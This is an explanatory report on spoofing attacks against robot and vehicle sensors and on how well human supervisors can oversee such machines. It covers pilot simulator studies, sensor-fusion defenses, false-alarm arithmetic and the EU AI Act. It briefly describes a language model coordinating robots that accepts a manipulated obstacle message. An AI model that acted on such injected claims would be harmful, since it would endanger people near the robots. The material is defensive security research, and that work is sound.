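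The 26 pilots then reached different diagnoses. Eight concluded that only the vertical guidance was wrong and used the rest of the landing system on their next approach. Eleven could not pinpoint the fault and avoided the whole system, using GPS or directions from a radar controller instead. Six landed by sight, and one used a different radio beacon. Everyone landed safely, so a pilot with another reliable way to land does not need a complete diagnosis. The same would apply to a robot's supervisor who can stop the machine safely, but not to one who has to choose between two positions for a drone over the sea.

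In another European project, airline pilots encountered false satellite signals, known as spoofing, in a research simulator at the German Aerospace Center. *IACT Project* describes these simulated flights and uses the pilots' feedback to propose changes to training. According to Smith and colleagues, the pilots identified most of the attacks during the flight but missed some.

### Alarms that pilots switched off

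An alarm makes a problem easy to notice but does not show what caused it. In the other two flights by Smith and colleagues, false signals triggered safety alarms that pilots normally have to obey. One alarm warned of terrain just before landing. The other came from the collision avoidance system, which detects nearby aircraft by radio and tells pilots to climb or descend.

| False alarm | First reaction | Later reaction |
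|---|---|---|
| Terrain | 20 of 30 pilots abandoned the landing | 12 switched the system off |
| Collision | 29 of 30 followed the instructions | 26 turned off the instructions, including 11 who switched off the whole system |

The terrain alarm caused little lasting trouble. Seven of the ten pilots who ignored it and landed had identified it as false, and five of the ten said good weather had made them confident enough to continue. All but one of the pilots who abandoned the first attempt landed on the second. Most of those who switched the system off were sure of their position, so they saw little risk in doing without it.

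The collision alarms were more disruptive because they repeated. Pilots who turned off the instructions had first obeyed an average of about 4.5 of them, climbing or descending abruptly each time. Most eventually recognized that the other aircraft were false, partly because air traffic control could not see them and partly because real instructions are rare. Some pilots said they received one a year at most. Their training included no checklist for false collision alarms, and their responses varied. Two flew back to the airport they had left, and six made extra maneuvers to avoid aircraft that did not exist.

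The pilots knew that turning off the collision warning left the plane less protected, but many judged that constant interruptions were the greater danger. One called it a "crying wolf" effect. Drone supervisors might turn off their alarms much sooner than a designer expects, since these pilots did so after only a few false alarms. A sensitive sensor check can produce more than a hundred in an hour.

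The pilots knew the study was about cyberattacks, though not which systems would be affected or when, and they all faced the three false signals in the same order. They were therefore probably more suspicious than on an ordinary flight, and a crew that did not expect trouble might take longer to stop believing the alarms. However, working without a second pilot may have slowed their diagnosis, because a colleague might have helped. Eight of the 30 felt that the simulator heavily limited them, mostly because they had no copilot and the controls were not those of an Airbus.

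### Warning people about an attack

Warning people that an attack is possible might help them diagnose a false reading. *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?* (Gontar, Homans and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 22 pilots in a simulator, 21 of whom met the requirements for the analysis. The pilots flew an approach to Munich by hand and had to turn shortly before reaching a radio beacon. A needle in the cockpit pointed toward the beacon.

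For ten pilots, the needle swung around too early, as if the plane had already passed the beacon. Those who trusted it turned in the wrong place. For the other eleven, the needle worked normally. Every pilot flew the approach once with a warning and once without. The researchers deliberately made the warning vague. Air traffic control said that the plane might be under cyberattack but not which system was affected, and then refused further radio contact.

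| Situation | Turned in the right place | Reported workload (0 to 100) | Attention on navigation instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle normal, no warning | 11 of 11 | 24 | 27% |
| Needle normal, false warning | 8 of 11 | 37 | 23% |
| Needle false, no warning | 4 of 10 | 49 | 47% |
| Needle false, true warning | 7 of 10 | 42 | 39% |

Without a warning, 6 of 10 pilots who saw the false needle turned the wrong way, compared with none of 11 who saw a normal needle. If the needle had made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 4 times in 1,000. More than half of the pilots had accepted the false reading and thought they had flown past the beacon.

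The evidence on warnings is weaker. True warnings were associated with three more correct turns and false warnings with three fewer, but neither difference is statistically significant. If both differences were real, warnings this vague would improve decisions overall only if at least nearly half of them were true. More specific warnings might work better. The pilots said they would have liked to know which parts of the aircraft the attack affected and what the consequences might be.

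Warnings had a clearer effect on workload. A true warning slightly reduced it, probably because it explained the strange needle. A false warning raised it, because the pilots had to check instruments that were working properly. Head-mounted cameras that tracked the pilots' eyes showed that searching for the cause of a problem also left less attention for flying the plane. During normal flight, the pilots spent 60 percent of their attention on the basic instruments for speed, height and attitude. This fell to 39 percent after a false warning and to 35 percent when the needle was false and there was no warning.

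No pilot heard more than one false warning, so the experiment could not show whether pilots would stop believing the warnings after repeated false ones. Many of the A320 pilots did stop believing the collision alarms after repeated false ones.

Warnings for drone supervisors can also suggest what to do. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics professionals, describes tabletop simulations with active military drone pilots at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. A system automatically detected attacks and suggested responses, such as resetting a waypoint or switching from GPS to inertial navigation, which is less accurate but harder to falsify from outside. The pilots found the detection useful, but some did not react as the designers had anticipated. Recommended responses therefore need testing with the people who will receive them, even when the detector works well.

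### What experience and workload changed

The student pilot study compares experience levels most directly. More advanced students handled the false data better overall, and the link between level and outcome was statistically significant. They were also more likely to radio for help when unsure, although the experiment had no air traffic control.

The advanced students' faster responses are less certain than the published statistics suggest. The study reports an F statistic of 221.90 for the ten-second gap between beginners and advanced students. This statistic compares differences between groups with differences within them, and a value this high would normally mean that chance could not explain the gap. However, comparing the numbers used to label the experience levels (1, 2 and 3) with the three average response times also gives exactly 221.90. That comparison shows only that the times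 are larger numbers than the labels, not that experience matters. The gap may be real, but it comes from small groups, and the three averages don't show how much individual students varied.

Experience did not protect the pilots in the Munich experiment. Those who faced the false needle averaged about 6,060 flight hours, against about 950 for the others, yet they made more wrong turns. These results do not show that experience was harmful, because only one group faced the false needle, and individual pilots in that group had anywhere from 270 to 23,000 hours. But thousands of hours of normal flying do not guarantee protection against a false reading that looks normal. Gontar and colleagues point out that pilots learn from cues that are usually valid, and an attack can make a familiar cue misleading.

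Training on such attacks might therefore help more than general experience, but none of these experiments compared pilots who had this training with pilots who had not. In the A320 study, 28 of the 30 pilots thought simulator training for cyberattacks would be valuable. They told the experimenter this directly, which may have made their answers more favorable. Some warned that such training could teach pilots to ignore or distrust systems that usually work.

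Attacks can increase workload, and a high workload can cause people to miss attacks. The Munich pilots reported about twice the workload when the needle was false and no warning came, and 29 of the 30 A320 pilots said that the false collision alarms increased theirs. These figures show the effect of attacks on workload, but not how a supervisor who was already busy would perform.

A smaller test at Duke bears on that question. Elfar and colleagues had used people's ratings of the visual similarity between pairs of places to predict where a camera check would be reliable. From these predictions, they planned drone routes that avoided places an operator might confuse with one another. They then showed participants a picture of a drone's target and pictures of two places where an attack could have taken the drone, one from the planned route and one from the shortest route. Participants had to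 choose which of the two places looked less like the target.

Participants with enough time more often chose the picture from the planned route, as the researchers had hoped. Those under tight time limits showed no clear preference. In interviews, they said they had mostly chosen the upper picture because they had no time to look at the lower one. A supervisor under pressure may likewise have the right information on the screen and never look at it. The researchers cautioned that differences in participants' skill with images may also have affected the results.

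The calculations behind the planned routes suggest another reason to check early. In the team's model, later checks were less reliable because the longer a drone flew without a check, the more places an attacker could have taken it, including some that resembled its reported position. The model did not include the operator's skill or workload, so its results do not show how many drones one person can safely supervise.

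### Where human evidence is missing

The experiments with people reviewed here are about satellite positioning and aircraft radio systems. None tested whether a supervisor could detect false LiDAR points, hidden voice commands sent by ultrasound or laser, sound that disturbs a gyroscope, or electromagnetic interference with a camera. None involved a driverless car, a robot on the ground or a machine controlled by a VLA model.

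Even within aviation, most participants were pilots responding to their own cockpit instruments. Only the Duke University and Creech experiments involved people supervising drones remotely, and the Creech account gives no success rates. The Duke simulator can vary how abrupt an attack is and whether a drone raises a warning, so researchers could use it to test how remote supervisors respond to warnings that are sometimes false.

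Results from aircraft may not apply to cars with LiDAR, because the supervisor of a car has much less time. The student pilots took 46.7 seconds on average, and a car at 60 km/h would cover nearly 780 meters in that time. But a safety driver who can see a pedestrian does not have to diagnose a sensor fault before braking. A remote supervisor who sees a gap in the LiDAR data has a harder task, because the gap could mean an empty road, a failed sensor or a hidden person.

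A supervisor could easily notice the stripes that camera interference puts across a robot's video, but might blame a loose cable, just as the student pilots first suspected a broken instrument. A supervisor who stopped the robot to inspect the cable would prevent an accident despite the wrong diagnosis, but one who waited for the picture to clear might not.

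## Tests of defenses that compare sensors and raise alarms

A supervisor who sees stripes in a robot's video can't easily tell whether an attack or a loose cable caused them. Software can compare readings from a machine's sensors many times a second, then discount one sensor, estimate its correct reading, stop the machine or alert a person. Researchers have tested each of these responses, but mostly without a supervisor.

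### How fusion weighs its sources

Driverless cars usually combine position readings with a Kalman filter, which repeats two steps. It predicts the car's position from its last estimate and its measured motion, then moves the prediction part of the way toward each new reading. For position along a line, if the prediction is *x* and the reading is *z*, the new estimate is

*x + K(z − x)*, where *K = P/(P + R)*.

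*P* and *R* are the variances (squared standard deviations) of the prediction and the reading, so an uncertain prediction gives the reading more weight.

Suppose GPS readings have a standard deviation of 0.3 meters. When the other sensors work well and the prediction's standard deviation is 0.1 meters, *K* is 0.1, and a GPS error of 1 meter moves the estimate by 10 centimeters. When the other sensors are noisy and the prediction's standard deviation is 0.6 meters, *K* is 0.8, and the same error moves the estimate by 80 centimeters.

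Most filters also discard readings that are too far from the prediction, but they allow a larger distance when the prediction is less certain. With a common threshold, the filter would discard GPS readings more than 0.62 meters from the prediction in the first case and more than 1.31 meters from it in the second. It would therefore reject the 1-meter error when the other sensors were working well and accept it when they were not.

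*Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) used recorded sensor data to examine how much false GPS could affect the fusion software in Baidu's Apollo driving system. Fusion usually limited the damage. Even in a worst-case analysis, 71 percent of the errors were under 50 centimeters, too small to take a car off the road. A few were larger than 2 meters, because the other sources were relatively uncertain and GPS came to dominate the estimate so much that the software rejected the true sources.

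*Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (2026), a survey, describes a more general form of this problem, which is that fusion software cannot yet accurately judge the quality of incoming data. It calls for weights that adapt as the quality changes. These should help when a sensor becomes visibly noisy, but they would help less against a counterfeit signal that looks as precise as a real one.

### A check against the lane markings

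In *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023) later built a defense called LD3 around the car's camera, which the fusion software did not use. Driverless cars already carry cameras to detect obstacles, and lane detection software can use the same images to measure how far the car is from the center of its lane. LD3 compares this distance with the one implied by the fused position. If the two differ too much, it stops the car in its lane.

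On recorded drives, LD3 detected every attack before the car would have touched a lane line, and it raised no false alarms. The team also tested it on a self-driving, vehicle-sized chassis. With LD3, the vehicle stopped in the center of its lane, but without it, the vehicle left the lane and the team had to stop it by hand.

The team also adapted a method designed for drones and small robots, which predicts a vehicle's position from its control commands. On cars, it did about as well as random guessing. A car's motion is harder to model, especially at high speed and on curves, and an error of less than half a meter can take the car out of its lane. Good results on a drone may therefore be weak evidence that a method will work on a car.

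LD3 needs lane markings, which are often missing at intersections, but only 15 of the 1,813 starting points for an attack in the recorded data led to a dangerous position on a stretch without markings. The defense also assumes that nobody falsifies the camera and position data at the same time. Shen and colleagues consider such a combined attack difficult today.

With only two sources, LD3 cannot determine for certain which is wrong, but the car still needs a position to steer by while it slows down. LD3 therefore combines the two and gives less weight to whichever would push the car sideways more aggressively.

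### Duplicate sensors and different sensors

Redundant sensors measure the same or closely related things so that software can compare or switch between them. Some drone flight controllers, including Pixhawk, combine several inertial sensors that resonate at different frequencies, according to the survey by Zhang, Luo and colleagues. A sound that disturbs one sensor should leave the others working.

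The gyroscope tests described earlier give a rough idea of the benefit of using two different types. Seven of the 15 types resonated with sound. If a designer picked one type at random and installed two of them, there would be a 47 percent chance that both were susceptible. With two different types picked at random, the chance would be 20 percent, and even two susceptible types would usually resonate at different frequencies.

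A different kind of sensor can help even more. Romano, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing the Effects of Detected GNSS Spoofing Patterns on an Aircraft*, simulated how a drone responds to the circular false tracks that now appear in many parts of the world. Some patterns made the drone crash, but an independent measurement of its heading (the direction it points) helped prevent this.

Redundancy fails when one disturbance reaches every sensor. For example, Xiao and colleagues describe interference that travels through a machine's wiring and can affect all the sensors connected to it. Extra sensors also take up space and cost money, and adding inertial sensors to a drone means changing its circuit board and flight software. Xiao and colleagues suggest instead using a single chip with several sensing elements that resonate at different frequencies, so that at least one keeps working.

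The additional source can also be outside the machine. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2026) cites detectors that use information from other connected vehicles or from roadside infrastructure. Zhang and colleagues point out that such checks depend on good communication and trustworthy participants.

### Movement that does not fit the reported position

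Anomaly detection looks for readings that differ from those in normal operation. The residual test described earlier does this with equations, but a detector can also learn normal patterns from examples.

The East Texas A&M team took the second approach with its 96 recorded drone flights. Its detectors ignored all GPS-related data and examined how fast the drone moved, in what direction and for how long. In the 54 spoofed flights, the drone received either one fixed false location or a series of changing ones. The team held out 22 whole flights for testing, so the detectors could not score well by recognizing flights they had been trained on.

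Harrison reports that the team compared eight AI models. The best had already learned patterns from large collections of other data recorded over time. One of these, Chronos, scored 97.5 percent using only ten consecutive readings. The score combines the share of abnormal sequences a model caught with the share of its alerts that were correct.

Harrison's article gives no separate false-alarm rate, and very different detectors could get the same combined score. A detector that never raised a false alarm but missed about 5 percent of the abnormal sequences would score 97.5 percent. A detector that caught every abnormal sequence but flagged about 5 percent of the normal ones would get the same score if the test contained equal numbers of normal and abnormal sequences. If this second detector checked a drone every ten seconds, the drone's supervisor would get about 18 false alarms an hour.

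An earlier thesis from the same university, *Trajectory-Driven Intelligent System for UAV Location Integrity Checks* (Shin, 2025), reports classification performance of up to 98.9 percent with a false-alarm rate below 1 percent, also without GPS-specific data. At one check every ten seconds, a 1 percent rate would still mean three or four false alarms an hour.

Both studies used recorded flights, and the East Texas team has not yet run its checks on a flying drone. The approach also relies on the motion sensors, which sound can disturb.

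Slow errors are harder to catch than sudden ones. *Time series data-driven UAV sensor attack detection* (Chen, Zhou and Xue, 2026) tested a detector on a quadrotor drone. The detector reached a combined score of 99.71 percent for constant false offsets. For readings that drifted gradually, it used a running average that gives recent errors more weight, so small errors in the same direction add up while random noise mostly cancels. This cut the detection delay from 119 time steps to 39, but the drone would still use false data during those 39 steps.

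In dense cities, reflected satellite signals cause high false-alarm rates in single-antenna detectors, according to *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026).

### Lasers aimed at a camera

Some detectors look for damage in a sensor's reading itself. Vanderbilt University's *Blinded by the Beam* summarizes a 2026 study in which Solanki, Amiri and colleagues developed a real-time defense against lasers aimed at a vehicle's camera. This defense tries to identify damaged images, whereas adversarial training tries to make an AI model tolerate them.

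The team found that even a fixed laser pattern could make object recognition less accurate and interfere with the fusion of camera and LiDAR data. Some patterns left streaks or colored marks that simple image filters could find, but subtler ones required an analysis of the shapes in the image. The detector combined both methods and was more than 90 percent accurate on a compact computer that a vehicle could carry.

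Accuracy of 90 percent on individual images is useful only if the software combines results over time. If the detector wrongly flagged even 5 percent of normal images, a camera taking ten images a second would produce a false flag every two seconds on average. A supervisor could not respond to each flag, but a driving system might slow down when many images in a row looked damaged.

A supervisor watching the same video might see a bright streak without the detector. The detector is more valuable for the subtle patterns and for machines whose video nobody watches.

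### Sensors that test their own signals

LiDAR, radar and ultrasonic rangefinders send out a signal and measure what comes back, so they can test whether a response is genuine. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016) describes one such test, called PyCRA. The sensor changes its signal at secret, random moments, for example by briefly switching it off, and a genuine response changes too. If a strong signal keeps arriving while the sensor is silent, it comes from another source. The pulse fingerprinting in newer LiDARs is a related idea.

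The method relies on a physical delay in the attacker's equipment, which needs time to detect the change and adjust, however fast its computer is. PyCRA can also briefly weaken its signal, which makes the moment of the change harder to detect.

The team tested PyCRA on magnetic sensors like those that measure wheel speed in cars, and on readers for radio-frequency tags. In the team's simulation of a car braking on ice, one false wheel-speed reading interfered with the anti-lock brakes, and the car skidded off the road. In the experiments, PyCRA detected false signals and reduced their effect on the magnetic sensors.

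PyCRA can fail if the sensor takes readings too slowly. Suppose the attacker's equipment needs one millisecond to react. A sensor that takes a reading every tenth of a millisecond has about ten chances to detect the wrong response, while one that takes a reading every ten milliseconds will probably miss it. The method also cannot protect GPS receivers, ordinary cameras or microphones, because they only receive signals and emit none that PyCRA could vary.

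### Replacing a false reading, or stopping

Once software has identified a false reading, it can replace that reading with an estimate. It might base the estimate on the readings before and after a short gap, or on data from other sensors. The LiDAR experiment in which a sensor kept 73 percent of its points under attack shows how much of a disturbed reading can survive when software removes the false part.

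Estimates get worse with time. Suppose a drone loses GPS and calculates its position from an accelerometer with a constant error of 0.05 meters per second squared. The position error is half the acceleration error times the square of the time, so it is 2.5 meters after 10 seconds and 90 meters after a minute. The student pilots in the previous section took an average of 46.7 seconds to respond to false data. By then, the drone's estimate would be off by about 55 meters.

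Shen and colleagues note that earlier recovery methods relied on a person to take over as soon as possible. Those methods also assumed that a separate detector had correctly identified the attack. If the detector was wrong, the recovery software would replace a true reading with a worse estimate.

A fallback avoids this problem by ending or simplifying the task. In the LD3 tests, the car always stopped without crossing a lane line. Shen and colleagues chose to have the car stop in its lane because this leaves the least time for the error to grow. However, a car that stops in traffic can be hit from behind, as happened in the simulated mirror attack described earlier. A drone that lands where it is may come down in the sea, as one did in 2024 after a cross-check between its satellite receivers failed.

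Automatic fallbacks also mean that every false alarm interrupts the machine's work. Anyone who can trigger the alarm can stop the machine, even if they cannot steer it.

### Coverage and cost

Xiao and colleagues rated these defenses on the same scales as the hardware defenses described earlier and listed the attacks each could address. "All four" in the table means sound, lasers, interference through the air and interference through wiring.

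| Defense | Attacks covered | Skill needed | Cost | Effect on normal use | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant sensors | All except interference through wiring | Moderate | High | High | High |
| Combining several models or sources | All four | Expert | High | High | Medium |
| Anomaly detection | All four | Expert | Medium | Medium | High |
| Data recovery | All four | Expert | Medium | Low | Medium |

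Data recovery looks cheap for its coverage, but it usually also needs a detector, which adds to the cost. Redundant sensors are rated highest for cost, disruption and upkeep, but the other defenses often depend on them because software needs something to compare a reading with.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose spoofing occurs in 1 of every 10,000 hours of operation, and a detector catches it in 99 percent of those hours and raises one false alarm per 1,000 normal hours. In a million hours, 100 involve spoofing, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also raises about 1,000 false alarms in the other 999,900 hours. Only about 9 percent of the roughly 1,099 alarms are real.

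Even if the detector caught every attack, the share of its alarms that are real would still be 9 percent. That share would rise much more if the detector raised fewer false alarms or worked in a place where spoofing is common. The table shows the share in these cases, assuming the detector still catches 99 percent of spoofing.

| Hours with spoofing | One false alarm per 1,000 hours | One false alarm per 10,000 hours |
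|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 9% |

A supervisor can have time to check every alarm even when most are false. In the original example, someone responsible for 20 robots that each work 2,000 hours a year would get about 44 alarms a year, 4 of them real, and could easily check them all if each took a minute. The greater danger may be that the supervisor stops checking carefully after ten false alarms in a row, as many of the A320 pilots did after far fewer.

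The example also assumes a lower false alarm rate than current detectors achieve. A detector that checks every ten seconds and flags 1 percent of normal readings as abnormal raises 3.6 false alarms an hour, which is 3,600 times the rate in the example. Software could wait for three abnormal results in a row before raising an alarm. This would add only 20 seconds of delay and, if the errors were independent, cut false alarms to about one per 2,800 hours. But a gust of wind can easily last through three checks, so the real improvement would be smaller.

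To be 95 percent confident that a detector raises less than one false alarm per 1,000 hours, researchers would need about 3,000 hours of normal operation without a false alarm. The 22 held-out flights in the East Texas study would have provided less than 1 percent of that, even if each had lasted an hour.

Some alarms are useful even when no spoofing has occurred. The drone that climbed out of the Durham display had corrupted position estimates but no known attacker, and its operator would have wanted a warning. A warning that sensors disagree can be correct whatever the cause, including a fault that would make a warning of an attack false.

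### What an alarm should show

The pilots in the Munich experiment received a warning without being told which system was affected, and they said they would have liked to know. A useful alarm for a robot would show which sensors disagree, when the disagreement began, and which source can still be trusted.

An alarm should first show that the sensors disagree, because software can blame the wrong one. In the worst cases in the 2020 fusion study, the software rejected the true sources and kept the false one. An alarm that listed only the rejected sensors would have led the supervisor to suspect the working ones. Showing the position reported by each source would avoid this, and some contradictions are easy to understand. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* gives the examples of a reported position that turns the wrong way, stays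 frozen while the vehicle moves, or moves while the vehicle is stationary.

*SpoofTrackBench* (2025) plots a drone's true and false tracks together and shades the area in which the software rejects false detections, so a viewer can see at once where the tracks separate. A supervisor's display could use a similar plot, but it would have to replace the true track, which researchers know in a benchmark, with an estimate from other sensors and show how uncertain that estimate is.

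A supervisor who knows when the sensors began to disagree knows which earlier readings to doubt. The disagreement may have begun well before the alarm, particularly if the error grew slowly. The supervisor can also use that time to estimate how far away the machine could be. If a drone flies at up to 10 meters per second and its sensors last agreed a minute ago, it should be within 600 meters of the position they gave then, provided that position was right.

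An alarm needs evidence to identify which of two conflicting sources to trust. A third sensor of a different kind might agree with one of them, or nearby machines might report the same GPS problem. A failed authentication check is weaker evidence because jamming can also cause it. If a drone has only two sources and no evidence favors either, the alarm should show that the drone's position is unconfirmed and how long it can safely keep flying while the supervisor looks for another way to check the position.

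## What the evidence implies for human oversight

When an alarm marks a drone's position as unconfirmed, the supervisor needs another way to check it, and many remote supervisors have none. This does not prove that people cannot properly oversee a machine if its sensors respond to signals people cannot sense.

### An argument that oversight is weak

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

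1. A robot acts on its sensor readings.
2. To oversee the robot, a supervisor must be able to tell its justified actions from its unjustified ones.
3. To tell them apart, the supervisor must know whether the readings behind them are true.
4. People cannot sense some of the signals that produce those readings.
5. Human oversight of the resulting actions is therefore weak.

Robots act on their sensor readings, but other factors also affect their behavior, so a false reading doesn't always change it. Tracking software may ignore an object that appears in only one scan, and two of the AI models in the robot-arm experiments mostly ignored a false spoken instruction. But a false reading creates a problem for a supervisor even if it changes the robot's behavior only some of the time.

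Calling a robot's action "justified" can mean that it fits the sensor readings or that it fits the actual scene. If a car brakes on an empty road because its LiDAR readings show a wall, the braking fits only the readings. An investigator who suspects the driving software wants to know whether the action fit the readings, while a supervisor who wants to prevent an accident needs to know whether it fits the scene.

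A supervisor can often tell whether a robot is acting correctly without knowing whether its sensor readings are true, so oversight is often possible even when people cannot check those readings. Someone who sees an empty road knows that the car has no reason to brake, even without access to the LiDAR data. Nor do true readings guarantee that the robot will act correctly, because its software can misinterpret them.

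People's inability to sense the signals also matters less than it may seem. Nobody can sense genuine GPS signals either, and ships' crews have navigated by them for decades. A hidden signal prevents a supervisor from noticing an error only if everything the supervisor knows about the scene depends on the sensors that the signal affects.

Nor does a supervisor always need to be sure that an action is wrong before stopping the robot. Suppose *p* is the probability that the robot is making a dangerous mistake, *H* is the harm if it continues, and *C* is the cost of a needless stop. Stopping is the better choice when *pH* is greater than *(1 − p)C*, which means

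*p > C/(C + H)*.

If continuing could do 100 times as much harm as a needless stop, the supervisor should stop the robot once the probability of that harm exceeds about 1 percent. This may be the case for a slow robot in a warehouse. Stopping a drone over the sea, however, could mean losing it. If continuing could do only twice as much harm as a needless stop, the supervisor should wait until the probability exceeds 33 percent.

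The evidence suggests that human oversight is weak when all of a supervisor's information comes through the affected sensors and the false readings look normal. It is also weak when the supervisor could recognize the error but has too little time to prevent harm.

### Behavior, instruments and eyesight

A supervisor can notice an error by watching the robot's behavior if the error makes the robot do something odd, such as leave its hover point. This does not work when the behavior looks normal, as when a car fails to detect a pedestrian and keeps driving. Recognizing odd behavior also requires knowing what the robot should be doing, and a remote supervisor may depend on the robot's sensors for that too.

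Instruments can partly make up for the limits of human senses. For example, a dummy circuit can turn radio interference into a reading that a supervisor can see. But such an instrument detects only the kinds of signal its designers expected, and it may be wrong. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research lab for the safety of physical AI, point out that before software can check whether a robot's surroundings are safe, something has to convert those surroundings into data, and this usually involves AI perception that may also be unsafe. Instruments that measure one simple thing, such as a pressure mat that detects a person's weight, avoid this problem because they don't have to interpret a scene.

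People can supervise a machine without directly sensing what it measures. Pilots have long relied on instruments, and in cloud they learn to trust them over their own sense of balance. But pilots can check one instrument against others, and most of those in the Munich experiment who saw a false needle without a warning still turned in the wrong place. A drone supervisor who has only a satellite-based map has nothing to check it against.

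A person who can see the real scene may judge it better than the robot, partly because people can recognize situations that the robot's designers did not foresee. But LiDAR works in the dark and may detect an object that a shelf hides from the person, so if a robot stops and a person sees nothing in its way, either of them could be wrong.

### Four ways to supervise a robot

The table compares four arrangements by what the supervisor can observe and how much time there is to act.

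| Supervisor | Signal | Reading | Behavior | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person on the scene | Only if people can sense it | Only if the robot displays it | Seen directly | Seconds while the robot is moving |
| Remote operator with only the robot's sensors | Only if the robot measures it | As the screen presents it | Only as those sensors report it | Seconds, minus any delay in the video or in noticing |
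| Remote operator with an independent view | Only if an instrument measures it | As the screen presents it | Through a source the signal may not reach | The same, minus the time to compare sources |
| Reviewer of logs | Only if an instrument recorded it | In detail, if recorded | Reconstructed | Hours or weeks, but after the event |

Remote operators lack some of the cues that people on board a vehicle have. *AV Safety with a Telepresent Driver or Remote Safety Operator* (2022) lists limited visual coverage, missing sound and the lack of road feel among the difficulties of supervising a driverless car remotely. People on board the Texas yacht could feel it turn, which an operator on shore could not have done.

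An independent view also has to be easy to use. *Attune* (2026), a study of robot operators' attention, reviews research showing that operators' performance depends partly on sensor reliability and on how the robot presents its autonomy. A poor interface can direct their attention to the wrong place. Even a good independent view can go unused, as it did for most drivers in the navigation experiment.

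A remote operator can also make things worse. Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* describes an incident in which a remote operator's bad advice led a Waymo car to behave dangerously, although no injuries were reported. Robotaxi companies usually say that these assistants only advise and that the car's computer remains responsible for safety. Koopman objects that this allows a person to give information that directly causes a crash without being responsible for it. A remote operator who believes a false sensor reading could give similarly harmful advice.

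### A warehouse robot stops for nothing

Suppose a robot is carrying a pallet down a warehouse aisle when its LiDAR reports an object a few meters ahead. The robot stops, but the aisle is empty. The cause might be an attacker's laser, a reflection from plastic wrapping or a faulty sensor.

A worker in the aisle can see within seconds that nothing is in the robot's way, even without knowing what the LiDAR reported. The cause of the false reading still matters when deciding whether to leave the robot in service, because a sensor that falsely detects an object may later miss a person. If the worker just restarts the robot each time, nobody will investigate the cause.

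A remote operator who has only the robot's LiDAR data sees a false object on the screen and a robot that seems to have stopped correctly for it. The operator will probably wait or send someone to clear the aisle, so the error causes a delay but is unlikely to hurt anyone. If the robot also has a camera, its picture may reveal the error, unless whatever disturbed the LiDAR also affected the camera.

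When a robot stops because its sensors report an object, but the ceiling camera shows an empty aisle, a remote operator has to decide which source to believe. Suppose that 95 of every 100 stops for reported objects are for real ones, and that the camera misses 10 percent of real objects because shelves or pallets hide them. In 100 stops, the aisle will look empty in all 5 false cases and about 9.5 real ones, so when it looks empty, there is still a 66 percent chance that an object is there. If the camera missed only 1 percent, the chance would be 16 percent.

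If driving into a real object would be 100 times as bad as waiting, the operator should restart the robot only when the chance of an object is below about 1 percent. Neither chance is that low. A second camera that also missed 1 percent of objects would bring the chance down to about 0.2 percent, but only if the two cameras tended to miss different objects. An independent view can therefore justify doubting a reading without justifying overruling it.

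Other robots could provide more evidence. *Containing Behavioral Cascades from Manipulated Claims in LLM-Powered Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) studies a similar problem, in which a language model that coordinates several robots accepts a false message about obstacles. The model then treats the reported locations as blocked, but any robot that scans one of them can provide evidence that it is clear. The study assumes accurate scans. In the warehouse, a second robot with the same type of LiDAR might react to the same reflection or laser, so its scan would be weaker evidence than a camera image.

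A person reviewing logs may be unable to tell a false stop from a correct one, because both logs may show only an obstacle report followed by a stop. More detailed records from several days could narrow down the cause. If only one robot stops when nothing is in its way, and it does so all over the building, its sensor is probably the problem. If every robot stops in the same place, the cause is probably nearby, and if they stop there only on sunny afternoons, it may be light from a window.

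*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026) analyzes a kind of language-model-controlled robot in which no component keeps cryptographically signed logs of the commands, plans or sensor data it handles. After an accident, investigators could not trace an unsafe action to a particular instruction, plan or sensor input. Signed logs would help, but a signature proves only that nobody changed the record later, so a false sensor reading would also receive a valid signature.

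A robot that stops for nothing is easier to supervise, mainly because it is already standing still. The case would be far more dangerous if the false signal hid a worker from the robot. At 1.5 meters per second, a robot 6 meters from the worker would reach them in 4 seconds. If it brakes at 1 meter per second squared, it needs about 1.1 meters to stop, so the order to stop has to arrive within about 3.3 seconds. Someone in the aisle might give the order in time. A remote operator who checks 20 robots in turn would be watching this one only a twentieth of the time, even with a perfect ceiling camera, and someone reviewing logs would be too late to help the worker.

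### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has the most general rules on human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, supervisors must be able to:

- understand the system's limitations and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system reports
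- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or override that output
- interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight to match a system's risk and level of autonomy, but it does not require overseers to have a source of information separate from the system. A regulator could argue that overseers of a dangerous robot need such a source to meet the requirement, while a manufacturer could argue that a clear display and a stop button are enough. The article requires separate verification only for remote biometric identification, which at least two people must confirm before anyone acts on it. Those two people could both rely on the same source.

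Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the legal effects of the Act's unusual explicit mention of automation bias. The Act requires providers to enable supervisors to be aware of the bias, but awareness may not help much when sensor readings are false. The remote operator in the warehouse could be fully aware of the bias and still see nothing on the screen that contradicts the LiDAR.

The European Commission's *Article 15* covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. High-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise in their environment. Providers "may" use redundancy to achieve this, so duplicate or different sensors are optional. The systems must also resist outsiders who try to exploit their vulnerabilities, and providers must, where appropriate, protect them from inputs designed to make an AI model err.

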